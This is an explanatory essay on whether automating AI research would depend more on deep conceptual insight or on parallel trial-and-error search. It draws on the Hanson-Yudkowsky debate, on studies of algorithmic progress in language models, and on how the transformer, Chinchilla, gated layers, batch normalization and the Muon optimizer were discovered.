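# Does automating AI research depend more on deep conceptual insight or on parallel trial-and-error search?

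## What is the disagreement about?

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running experiments and interpreting the results. AI laboratories already use AI systems to write code and run tests, and people in the industry take seriously the prospect that AI could do the rest of the job. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written an essay about that prospect. How fast AI would improve if that happened depends partly on what drives progress in the field.

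Suppose a laboratory had a hundred thousand automated researchers that never tired, wrote competent code and followed instructions, but almost never had an original idea. Would AI improve ten times faster, twice as fast, or hardly faster at all? Someone who thinks progress comes mostly from many cheap experiments will expect a much larger speedup than someone who thinks it comes from a few deep ideas.

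### One improvement, from idea to large run

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets these numbers by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error, called the loss. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the piece that comes next.

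Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if each layer of the network rescaled its input before processing it, instead of rescaling its output afterwards. The change takes a few lines of code. To test it, she trains two small models that differ only in this change. Laboratories measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion pieces of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly an hour on one modern AI chip.

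Say the loss comes out at 3.300 the old way and 3.285 the new way. To judge whether that is a lot, she needs a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and computing power. A simple version uses computing power alone:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the computing power, E is the limit below which more computing power cannot reduce the loss, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to earlier runs. With E at 1.7 and α at 0.05, the compute-equivalent gain is (1.600 / 1.585)^20, or about 1.2, meaning the old method would have needed about 1.2 times as much computing power to reach the new loss.

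A difference of 0.015 may be luck, so she repeats the test from other random starting points. If she has changed several things at once, she runs ablations, experiments that each remove one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Then she tries larger models, because a change that helps a small network may do nothing for a big one, or may clash with another change the big one relies on. Finally, somebody has to decide whether to include the change in the large run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion pieces of text takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as a million of the small tests, so a laboratory will be reluctant to do it twice just to measure what the rescaling contributed.

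An agent, meaning an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human help, could do much of this. It could write the change, start the runs and compare the losses. Research taste looks harder to automate. It is the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results so that fewer experiments are wasted.

Taste might matter even when labour is free, because testing ideas still takes compute. Suppose each of the hundred thousand agents tests one idea a day at the small scale, and the hit rate, the share of tried ideas that are real improvements, is one in a thousand. The laboratory then finds a hundred improvements a day using a tenth of the compute of a large run. But if improvements can be detected only in tests a thousand times bigger, finding the same hundred takes the compute of a hundred large runs a day, which no laboratory could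 pay for. Researchers who raised the hit rate tenfold by picking better ideas would need only a tenth of the compute in either case to find as many improvements.

### What the word "insight" runs together

People who argue about whether AI research needs insight often have different properties of an idea in mind. One is how far the idea is from methods already in use. Another is whether someone reasoned their way to it or found it by trying things. A third is the resources needed to check whether it works.

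An idea can score high on one of these and low on another. The rescaling change is close to existing methods and easy to test at small scale, and a researcher could have found it either by analysing how signals grow from layer to layer or by shuffling operations until the loss fell. Training a familiar kind of network at a thousand times the usual size is barely a new idea, but testing it may take a laboratory's whole budget. A radically new way of sorting a list may take ingenuity to think of, but a computer can time it in seconds. Ideas far from existing methods don't have to come from reasoning, either. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself can find moves that no human teacher would have recommended.

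A conceptual insight is a new way of framing a problem or building a system that small changes to existing methods would be unlikely to reach. Parallel trial-and-error search means trying many candidate changes at once, measuring each, and keeping those that score better. The first term describes how far an idea is from existing methods and the second describes how an idea is found, so the two are not strict opposites. A wide enough search might in principle find a distant idea, but whether it could do so in practice depends on the time and resources needed to check each candidate. Tireless but unoriginal researchers do best when they have a clear score, a number that shows whether an attempt succeeded and can be computed quickly with few resources. Without one, they have no good way to tell which attempts worked.

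### The two positions

The argument for trial-and-error search is that small improvements multiply. If ten changes are independent and each cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 1.2, together they cut it by a factor of about 6, and none of them has to be brilliant. Most can be scored clearly by their effect on the loss, and a failed small test uses little computing power. Researchers without much originality can also make experiments more efficient, by writing faster code or catching a broken run early, so that the same chips can run more tests. A long series of small, measured steps can also lead to something very different from the starting point. On this view, much of what looks in hindsight like deep insight is an accumulation of small improvements, and a laboratory with enough agents and computing power would not need a genius to make progress.

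The opposing case is that refinement depends on an existing framework. Those ten changes were available because somebody had already chosen a kind of network and a way to train it. Changes within one framework tend to overlap, and fewer useful ones remain over time. The next framework may well perform worse at first than the refined old one, so a search that keeps only what scores better today would discard it. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the computing power used, so a small test can miss the changes that matter most. On this view, a few ideas account for most of the gains, and a hundred thousand unoriginal researchers would quickly exhaust the current framework and then be stuck.

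The two sides disagree about how soon changes like the one in the rescaling example would become scarce and what happens once they do, even if they agree on every detail of the example.

### Earlier forms of the dispute

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of this question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Their subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Yudkowsky thought this could carry one AI far past everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something more like the industrial revolution. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with a chain of inventions by various people, from gears to the steam engine to the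 railway, each building on the one before.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough for runaway progress, this team had them years before anyone else. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. One team that lost its funding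 is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that a good idea about self-improvement can exist for years without leading to much improvement.

Three years later, after a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the crux was how "chunky", or large, the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If they are large, one team might find one, build it into an AI, and have that AI find the next before all its rivals together could. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky expected large insights mostly because of evidence from humans. Humans completely outstripped chimpanzees, people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and the invention of science opened up many fields at once. Hanson explained each differently, arguing that culture lets insights accumulate once a species has enough of it, that mental abilities could correlate for reasons such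 as brain chemistry, and that science needed enough people in contact with one another.

Hanson cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, and that larger ones usually need many small ones to support them. He added that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That would make computing power the main cause of those successes, which weakens the case for large insights without strengthening the case for small ones. The evidence about chimpanzees and brains concerns how minds work, which is only distantly related to how researchers find a better training method.

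Some fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, compared both men's predictions with events and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one, but the AI advances that followed relied on enormous increases in computing power. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world by hand, but language models that learn from text far surpassed it. His mistake is relevant here because Cyc depended entirely on accumulating small contributions.

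On whether progress comes from large insights or small ones, the retrospective's author leaned towards Hanson, citing a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader objected that the key idea of the transformer, the network design behind both models, was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed mainly in using far more computing power, along with the engineering this required. The reader also conceded that outsiders did not know how GPT-4 worked. People can cite the same two models as evidence for small improvements, for one large idea, or for neither, and without measurements we can't tell which interpretation is right.

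Yudkowsky took up the argument again in 2021, this time with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, over whether AI progress would be smooth or come in jumps. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Christiano expected investment and capability to rise together without huge jumps, so that AI would change the world a great deal before it matched humans in general ability. Yudkowsky expected a phase change, in which AI would go from fairly unimpressive to strongly superhuman in a very short time.

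Christiano argues that a problem worth a lot of money attracts many people, who find the improvements one after another. He also argues that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, so others notice and fund it before it overtakes. Yudkowsky replies that the decisive advance may come from an area where few people are working. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, raised a difficulty for any argument from past averages. There may be a reachable algorithm that, unlike current ones, can reason about science as well as a person without vast computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and he was unsure how the usual low impact of innovations could help settle it. That seems right, but a long record of modest innovations is still a reason to put the odds of such an algorithm fairly low.

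Smooth progress is also weaker evidence than it may seem that AI advances through small ideas. A large idea produces smooth progress too if it starts out crude and takes years of work to become useful. A sudden jump can happen without a large idea if a laboratory combines fifty known tricks and spends ten times as much on a training run.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Both camps often cite Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps for a while, but progress then plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on search or learning at scale. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997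 used massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern occurred in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" describes how search beat expert understanding in chess and Go, but it offers no argument that discovering new AI methods resembles playing Go. Sutton does want AI agents that "can discover like we can", and people who favor trial and error can infer that search will perhaps beat expert understanding in AI research too, where people are just as attached to their own ideas. In the games, though, a program searches through positions, and a win or a loss at the end shows how well it did. A search through research ideas requires an experiment at every step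 and often has no such clear result.

Believers in large ideas can point out that somebody had to think of learning by self-play, or of treating speech as a statistical problem. Adding more rules about phonemes would not have led to the statistical approach. Many of the refinements that Sutton dismisses were the kind of modest, testable change that the other camp relies on, and by his account they helped in the short term. He says that computer vision researchers have thrown out the early methods, but he allows that modern networks keep convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and certain kinds of invariance, which people built in.

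Sutton says which approach won in each case, but he gives no figures for how much of the win came from the new method, the years of refinement after it, or faster machines.

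## How much of past progress came from a few large ideas?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Researchers measure it in compute-equivalent gains, such as the 1.2-fold gain from the rescaling change.

Gains multiply, so researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If one change gives a 100-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, the total is 1,000-fold, or three factors of ten. The larger change accounts for two of those factors, so it gets two-thirds of the credit.

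### A total without a list of causes

The estimate that researchers still argue over comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E its lower limit, as before. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2020 model is treated as a larger 2014 model trained on more text. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the growth rate that best matches the results.

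"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. From 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a reduction of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often date this figure to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. The computing power used for training grew even faster, by about a million-fold.

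Ho and colleagues gave the transformer, which replaced earlier designs for language models from 2017 onwards, its own term in the formula. They assumed that switching to it lowers the reducible part of the loss by a fixed percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to about 7.2 times the computing power. On a log scale, the transformer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total gain (log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.2). The confidence interval for the 7.2-fold estimate runs from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, so the share could be as low as 12% or as high as 38%.

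The central estimate leaves a gain of about 3,000-fold for everything else. Forty-four independent improvements of 1.2-fold each would produce that gain, which would fit the view that progress came from many small improvements, but nobody has identified those forty-four. The remainder is only a trend over time, and Ho and colleagues warned that their method can't reliably measure single innovations. They also didn't observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data.

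In their formula, a better method also saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one. They tried alternatives in which the exponents α and β change over time, and these predicted the results nearly as well. So the data could not show whether methods were improving for models of all sizes or mainly for the largest. The newest models were also usually the largest, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

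Another assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate badly, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, in an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

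### Old and new methods side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by training old and new designs under the same conditions. They started with ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computing power the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters after each error), the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments, and the way the network represents word order. They also tested normalization, the kind of rescaling the researcher in the earlier example was testing.

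Most of these changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. The choice of schedule made almost no difference, while normalization and the optimizer mattered most.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one piece at a time while keeping a running memory. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was a third smaller than expected. If the ten 1.2-fold changes in the argument for trial-and-error search overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would be about 3.4-fold instead of 6-fold.

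For changes that were hard to test in their setup, Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, with a gain of about 2-fold. They credited better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces, with 1.7-fold, and better data with at most 3-fold. These gains multiply to about 10-fold, or some 80-fold with the ablations included. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is nearly 300 times the 80-fold figure.

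Such a gap could close if some gains grow with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. One family of transformers had modern components, and a "retro" family used older versions of four of them. The curves for the two families stayed nearly parallel, which suggests that the refinements made since 2017 did not matter much more in larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM did grow, from 7.9 times more efficient at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the computing power of notable models in 2017 gave about 77 times.

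The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide additional computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it to make the model larger. Under their formula, a thousandfold increase in computing power should be used for a model about 155 times larger and only 6.5 times more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who named their model Chinchilla, found that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 32 times each for the same increase.

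Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas, without training any models, to calculate how much extra computing power laboratories needed if they followed Kaplan's older advice. They needed less than 10 times as much across much of the range that laboratories use, and 3.7 times as much at 2023 levels of computing power. The calculation assumes that laboratories had followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

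| Change | Gain at 2023 levels of computing power | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore get 88% of the credit. A factor of about 6.5 in the original 22,000-fold estimate remains unexplained. It could come from data, tokenizers and many small improvements, or the original estimate could be too high.

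The total is uncertain. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues kept that figure in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It differs from the current total mostly because they had put the gain from switching to the transformer at 725-fold. In the current version, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold depending on their assumptions. The share from the two big changes looks much more stable. It was close to 90% in the conference abstract, and the often-repeated 91% comes from an extrapolation to 2025 levels of computing power in a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper. Because the share is logarithmic, it barely changes when the total halves, so its stability is little reassurance about the extrapolation.

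### How a gain grows with computing power

In the scaling law from the rescaling example, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is computing power. If two methods have the same α, one beats the other by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage keeps growing. To match a transformer trained with computing power C, an LSTM needs G times as much, where

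G = k · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k · C^0.39

and k is a constant.

Two measurements are enough for a rough version of the same calculation. In the first version of the experiments, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Thirty times more computing power made the gain about four times larger, or 6.8 times larger for every hundredfold increase. If that trend held, the gain would be about 43-fold at 10^17 FLOP and 290-fold at 10^19. These two figures are illustrative, because the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10^17 FLOP. The formula with the fitted exponents gives nearly the same answer. It multiplies the gain by about 6 for every hundredfold increase in computing power, so 7.9-fold at 10^15 FLOP becomes about 280-fold at 10^19.

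Those figures treat 10^19 FLOP as the transformer's budget. If the LSTM has 10^19 FLOP instead, the gain on the same curves is only about 60-fold, because the transformer that matches it is much smaller. That is close to an earlier estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20- to 50-fold at around this scale. Any estimate of the transformer's efficiency gain therefore has to specify a compute budget and which of the two models it belongs to.

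Small errors in the exponents grow quickly over such distances. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, with the gain at 10^15 FLOP unchanged, the gain at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the 2025 level, would fall to a third of its value. Ho notes that the first version extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Transformers have also had years of tuning that LSTMs of this kind never got, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech models, but several studies of other architectures found little change in the exponents. The transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but the 352-fold figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

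When a design's advantage grows with computing power, methods can appear to improve every year without any new inventions. Suppose a laboratory trains the same design every year, a transformer with mixture of experts, and only increases the computing power. Its methods appear to get more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, by 63% in the first version of the calculation, but they are always 2 times better than an ordinary transformer. Part of the eight-month halving that Ho and colleagues found may therefore be the growing benefit of the transformer, which dates from 2017.

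### Improvement since the transformer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used these results to estimate how much the core training methods have improved since 2018, leaving aside the transformer and the right settings for it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that the improvement was probably less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He allows 2- to 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2-fold for tricks they left out. Byrnes says he is far from an expert and has never trained a language model. He first guessed 3- to 5-fold, then raised his estimate after readers pointed out things he had missed.

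The rest of his breakdown covers four kinds of progress. The first is techniques that let models handle long documents, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second is fitting the training program to particular chips. He thinks this might make training 20 times as efficient as a careless first attempt, but the gains are limited because no chip can run at more than full capacity. The third is better data, and the fourth is changes that add abilities but don't fit any measure of efficiency, such as training on human feedback.

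As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that spends $73 to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes splits this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from core training methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips and 8-fold from better data. He chose most of these factors so that they would multiply to 600. His account is therefore possible, but a split that credits methods more and data less would fit equally well.

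One reader objected that the field has produced more than forty innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six. The reader's list included many parts of recent Chinese models and an optimizer called Muon, which supposedly gives about a 2-fold gain by itself. A co-author replied that these innovations matter but came after mid-2023, when the study ends. That answers the objection for 2012 to 2023 but leaves open whether small improvements have become more important since. Byrnes's 2-fold allowance for the missing tricks is a guess.

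People inside the laboratories report much faster progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that companies regularly find improvements that multiply the value of their computing power, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and very occasionally by 10. He guessed that together these now multiply it by about 4 each year. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently and then fixes the problem, he thinks it may count the fix as an algorithmic gain even though it also counts the new chips. That is plausible, but Amodei knows of unpublished methods, while Ho, Gundlach and Byrnes could measure only public ones.

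### What efficiency figures leave out

Ho, Gundlach and their colleagues measured how well a model predicts text at the end of its main training run. That is a poor measure of the gains from better data. Training on carefully chosen explanations of science may greatly improve a model's answers to science questions while barely improving its predictions on a fixed sample of text. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that most recent progress may have come from data. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the computing power to train, although the 3% excludes the computing power used to train BERT itself.

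The measurements also miss post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho cites estimates of 5- to 30-fold gains from individual post-training techniques, and about 10-fold from the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models need more compute for inference, the use of a model after training, and this offsets part of the saving in training. Progress in inference can also differ from progress in training. Byrnes thinks running a model of fixed quality gets about three times cheaper each year, mostly because small models learn from ever better large ones.

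Even within the main training run, a count of floating-point operations misses some useful improvements. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing one of the transformer's central steps, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues say that several components with minimal efficiency gains made training much more stable. Stability matters a lot when a large run might otherwise fail halfway.

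With post-training included, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He admits that this seems strange, because it would put GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, a million-fold apart in efficiency, though their designs are not very different. He thinks better data and improvements that help more at larger scale explain much of the gap, but he isn't sure the numbers add up. He also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computing power, which is hard to explain by improvements that depend on scale.

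The omissions include evidence for both sides of the dispute. Choosing and filtering data looks like work that many competent but unoriginal researchers could do by testing one mixture after another, while training a model to reason before it answers looks more like a new way of framing the problem. If data has mattered as much as Ho suspects, the 12% share for small refinements understates how much trial and error contributes.

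### Does a large gain need a large idea?

The 88% figure rests on only two events, too small a sample to prove that insight drives AI. If big changes arrive at random, two in eleven years is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of anywhere from one every eighteen months to one every forty-five years. The rarity of such changes also doesn't show that they were hard to find, since few people may have been looking, or checking the candidates may have taken too many resources.

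Much of the gain also depended on money. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer and its refinements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer alone at 2023 levels of compute. At least two-thirds of the transformer's contribution therefore appeared only because laboratories paid for much larger training runs. But if the extrapolation is right, the same money spent on LSTMs would have achieved far less. The idea and the computing power multiplied each other's value, so the joint gain can't be meaningfully divided between them.

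Small improvements may have helped make those larger runs possible. Published figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025 show chips working at roughly 30% to 55% of their maximum speed, with little improvement over time. But the number of chips in a run grew enormously, and each increase brought new delays in moving data between them. Engineers had to keep solving such problems just to maintain the same efficiency. Studies of algorithmic progress count the result as more computing power, so they don't credit these small improvements.

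Finally, the size of a gain doesn't show how far the idea behind it was from existing methods. The Chinchilla correction is credited with a larger gain than mixture of experts and all the smaller refinements combined. But it was a better estimate of how to divide a compute budget, which researchers obtained by training many models and fitting a curve, and it left the network itself unchanged. If it doesn't count as a conceptual insight, only the transformer supports the case for insight in these figures.

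## How were the best-known advances found?

Researchers credit the transformer with most of the gains they have traced to particular changes, so how its inventors found it matters a great deal to the dispute. Five other famous advances are useful comparisons because people found them in very different ways.

### The transformer

In 2014 the leading neural translation programs were recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. One network read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck. They let the second network look back at the source sentence before writing each word, using learned weights to determine how much each source word counted.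 This mechanism is now called attention. Bahdanau, then an intern, later recalled that it worked on the first try. He considered it a nearly obvious idea that had only needed fast enough chips.

Attention was still an addition to a recurrent network. In a reply to Andrej Karpathy quoted in Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Bahdanau says he did not foresee it becoming the core operation. Jakob Uszkoreit, an engineer at Google, came closer to foreseeing this. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he dates the realisation behind the transformer to two years before the paper. He also co-wrote *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). Its model uses attention to match words between two sentences and judge whether one follows from the other. The basic version ignored word order but equalled the best results with almost ten times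 fewer parameters.

In *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) explains the case against recurrence with a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the". Whether "bank" means a riverbank depends on a later word, and a recurrent network has to carry the information across every word in between. The more steps this takes, the harder the connection is to learn. Reading one word at a time also wastes the capacity of modern chips, which are fast because they do many calculations at once.

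Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether. In their design each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with the keys of all the words and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a sentence of n words, a recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence, while an attention layer needs a small fixed number. The division by √d_k also came from reasoning. If the entries of a query and a key are random with variance 1, their comparison score has variance d_k, so long queries and keys give extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these extreme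 scores make softmax barely respond to training.

The transformer also took a lot of trial and error. A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants" and two teammates with building software that greatly sped up the research. According to NBC DFW, Illia Polosukhin went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch and built what may have been the first transformer. Llion Jones said at an NVIDIA conference that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better.

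The paper reports 18 variants of the base model. Using one set of attention weights per layer instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 points, but using 32 sets was also worse than using eight. Training the base model took 12 hours on one machine with eight chips, or 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less compute than three of the small tests in the rescaling example used. The model scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system, which combined several models. Half a day of training was therefore enough to show that the design was good at translation. Its growing advantage over the LSTM became clear only as laboratories trained much larger models.

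### Chinchilla

The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, began with an ordinary measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues revisited Kaplan's question with a bigger experiment, training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitting curves to the results. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same computing power.

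Later research, summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, traced Kaplan's error to mundane causes. Kaplan's models were small, and he did not count the parameters that convert words into lists of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. His warm-up, an initial period of gentle adjustments, also had a constant length, so it took up too much of the short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right answer but were at least partly wrong about why Kaplan's was wrong. They suspected the way he reduced the size of the adjustments later in training, but a subsequent study got the Chinchilla result without changing that.

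In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became huge and because finding it required many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones, which supports the first reason. More original thinkers would probably not have helped much, because a laboratory needed the budget for the experiment and a reason to doubt a published formula.

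### Two methods that outlived their explanations

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a simpler block. It multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a matrix W, applies a fixed curve called an activation function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2016 Yann Dauphin and colleagues had proposed gating, in which a layer computes two lists and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put gates into the transformer's block and tried one activation function after another. The version called SwiGLU, for example, is

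(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) · W₂

where V is an extra matrix, ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower, which cancels out the extra matrix.

He compared eight kinds of layer, with one full training run and four short ones for each. At the speed he reports, the runs add up to about 11 days on one cluster of 32 chip cores. After a full run, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, the best gated version. A gated layer with no activation function reached 1.648, so the gate's multiplication seems to matter more than the choice of activation function. The short runs, an eighth as long, ranked the five gated layers in the same order as the full runs. They were less reliable for small differences, since two ungated alternatives to ReLU looked slightly better than ReLU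 in the short runs but slightly worse after the full ones.

In "GLU Variants Improve Transformer", Noam Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helped and attributed the success "to divine benevolence". SwiGLU, one of the gated layers he tested, has nonetheless become a standard part of language models.

Batch normalization did come with an explanation. Researchers had long known that networks learn faster when their inputs are centred on zero and have a similar spread. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google applied the same treatment between the layers of an image network. For each signal x, they computed the mean μ and variance σ² over a batch of training examples and replaced x with

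γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where the network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They argued that every layer otherwise chases a moving target, because the layers before it keep changing. They called this internal covariate shift.

A network with normalization and other changes matched the original network's accuracy in about 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million. Normalization alone reduced the number to 13.3 million. Most of the remaining saving came from adjustments that normalization made possible, such as making each training step five times larger. The value of normalization was obvious at once, and within a year most leading image networks used it.

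Three years later Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation. They added random noise after the normalization, which made the signals shift more than in a network without normalization. The networks still trained almost as well as with ordinary batch normalization. Santurkar's team proposed that the method works by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. Ioffe and Szegedy's theory may still have led them to the method, since a wrong theory can suggest useful experiments.

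### Muon

Both mathematics and competition went into the optimizer Muon. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, published it in late 2024 with several collaborators. Most optimizers treat the parameters in a layer as separate numbers. Muon treats them as a matrix. Any matrix of proposed adjustments M can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ says how strongly M pushes in each. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with something close to U Vᵀ, which pushes equally in all of them, on the theory that the weak directions also matter for learning.

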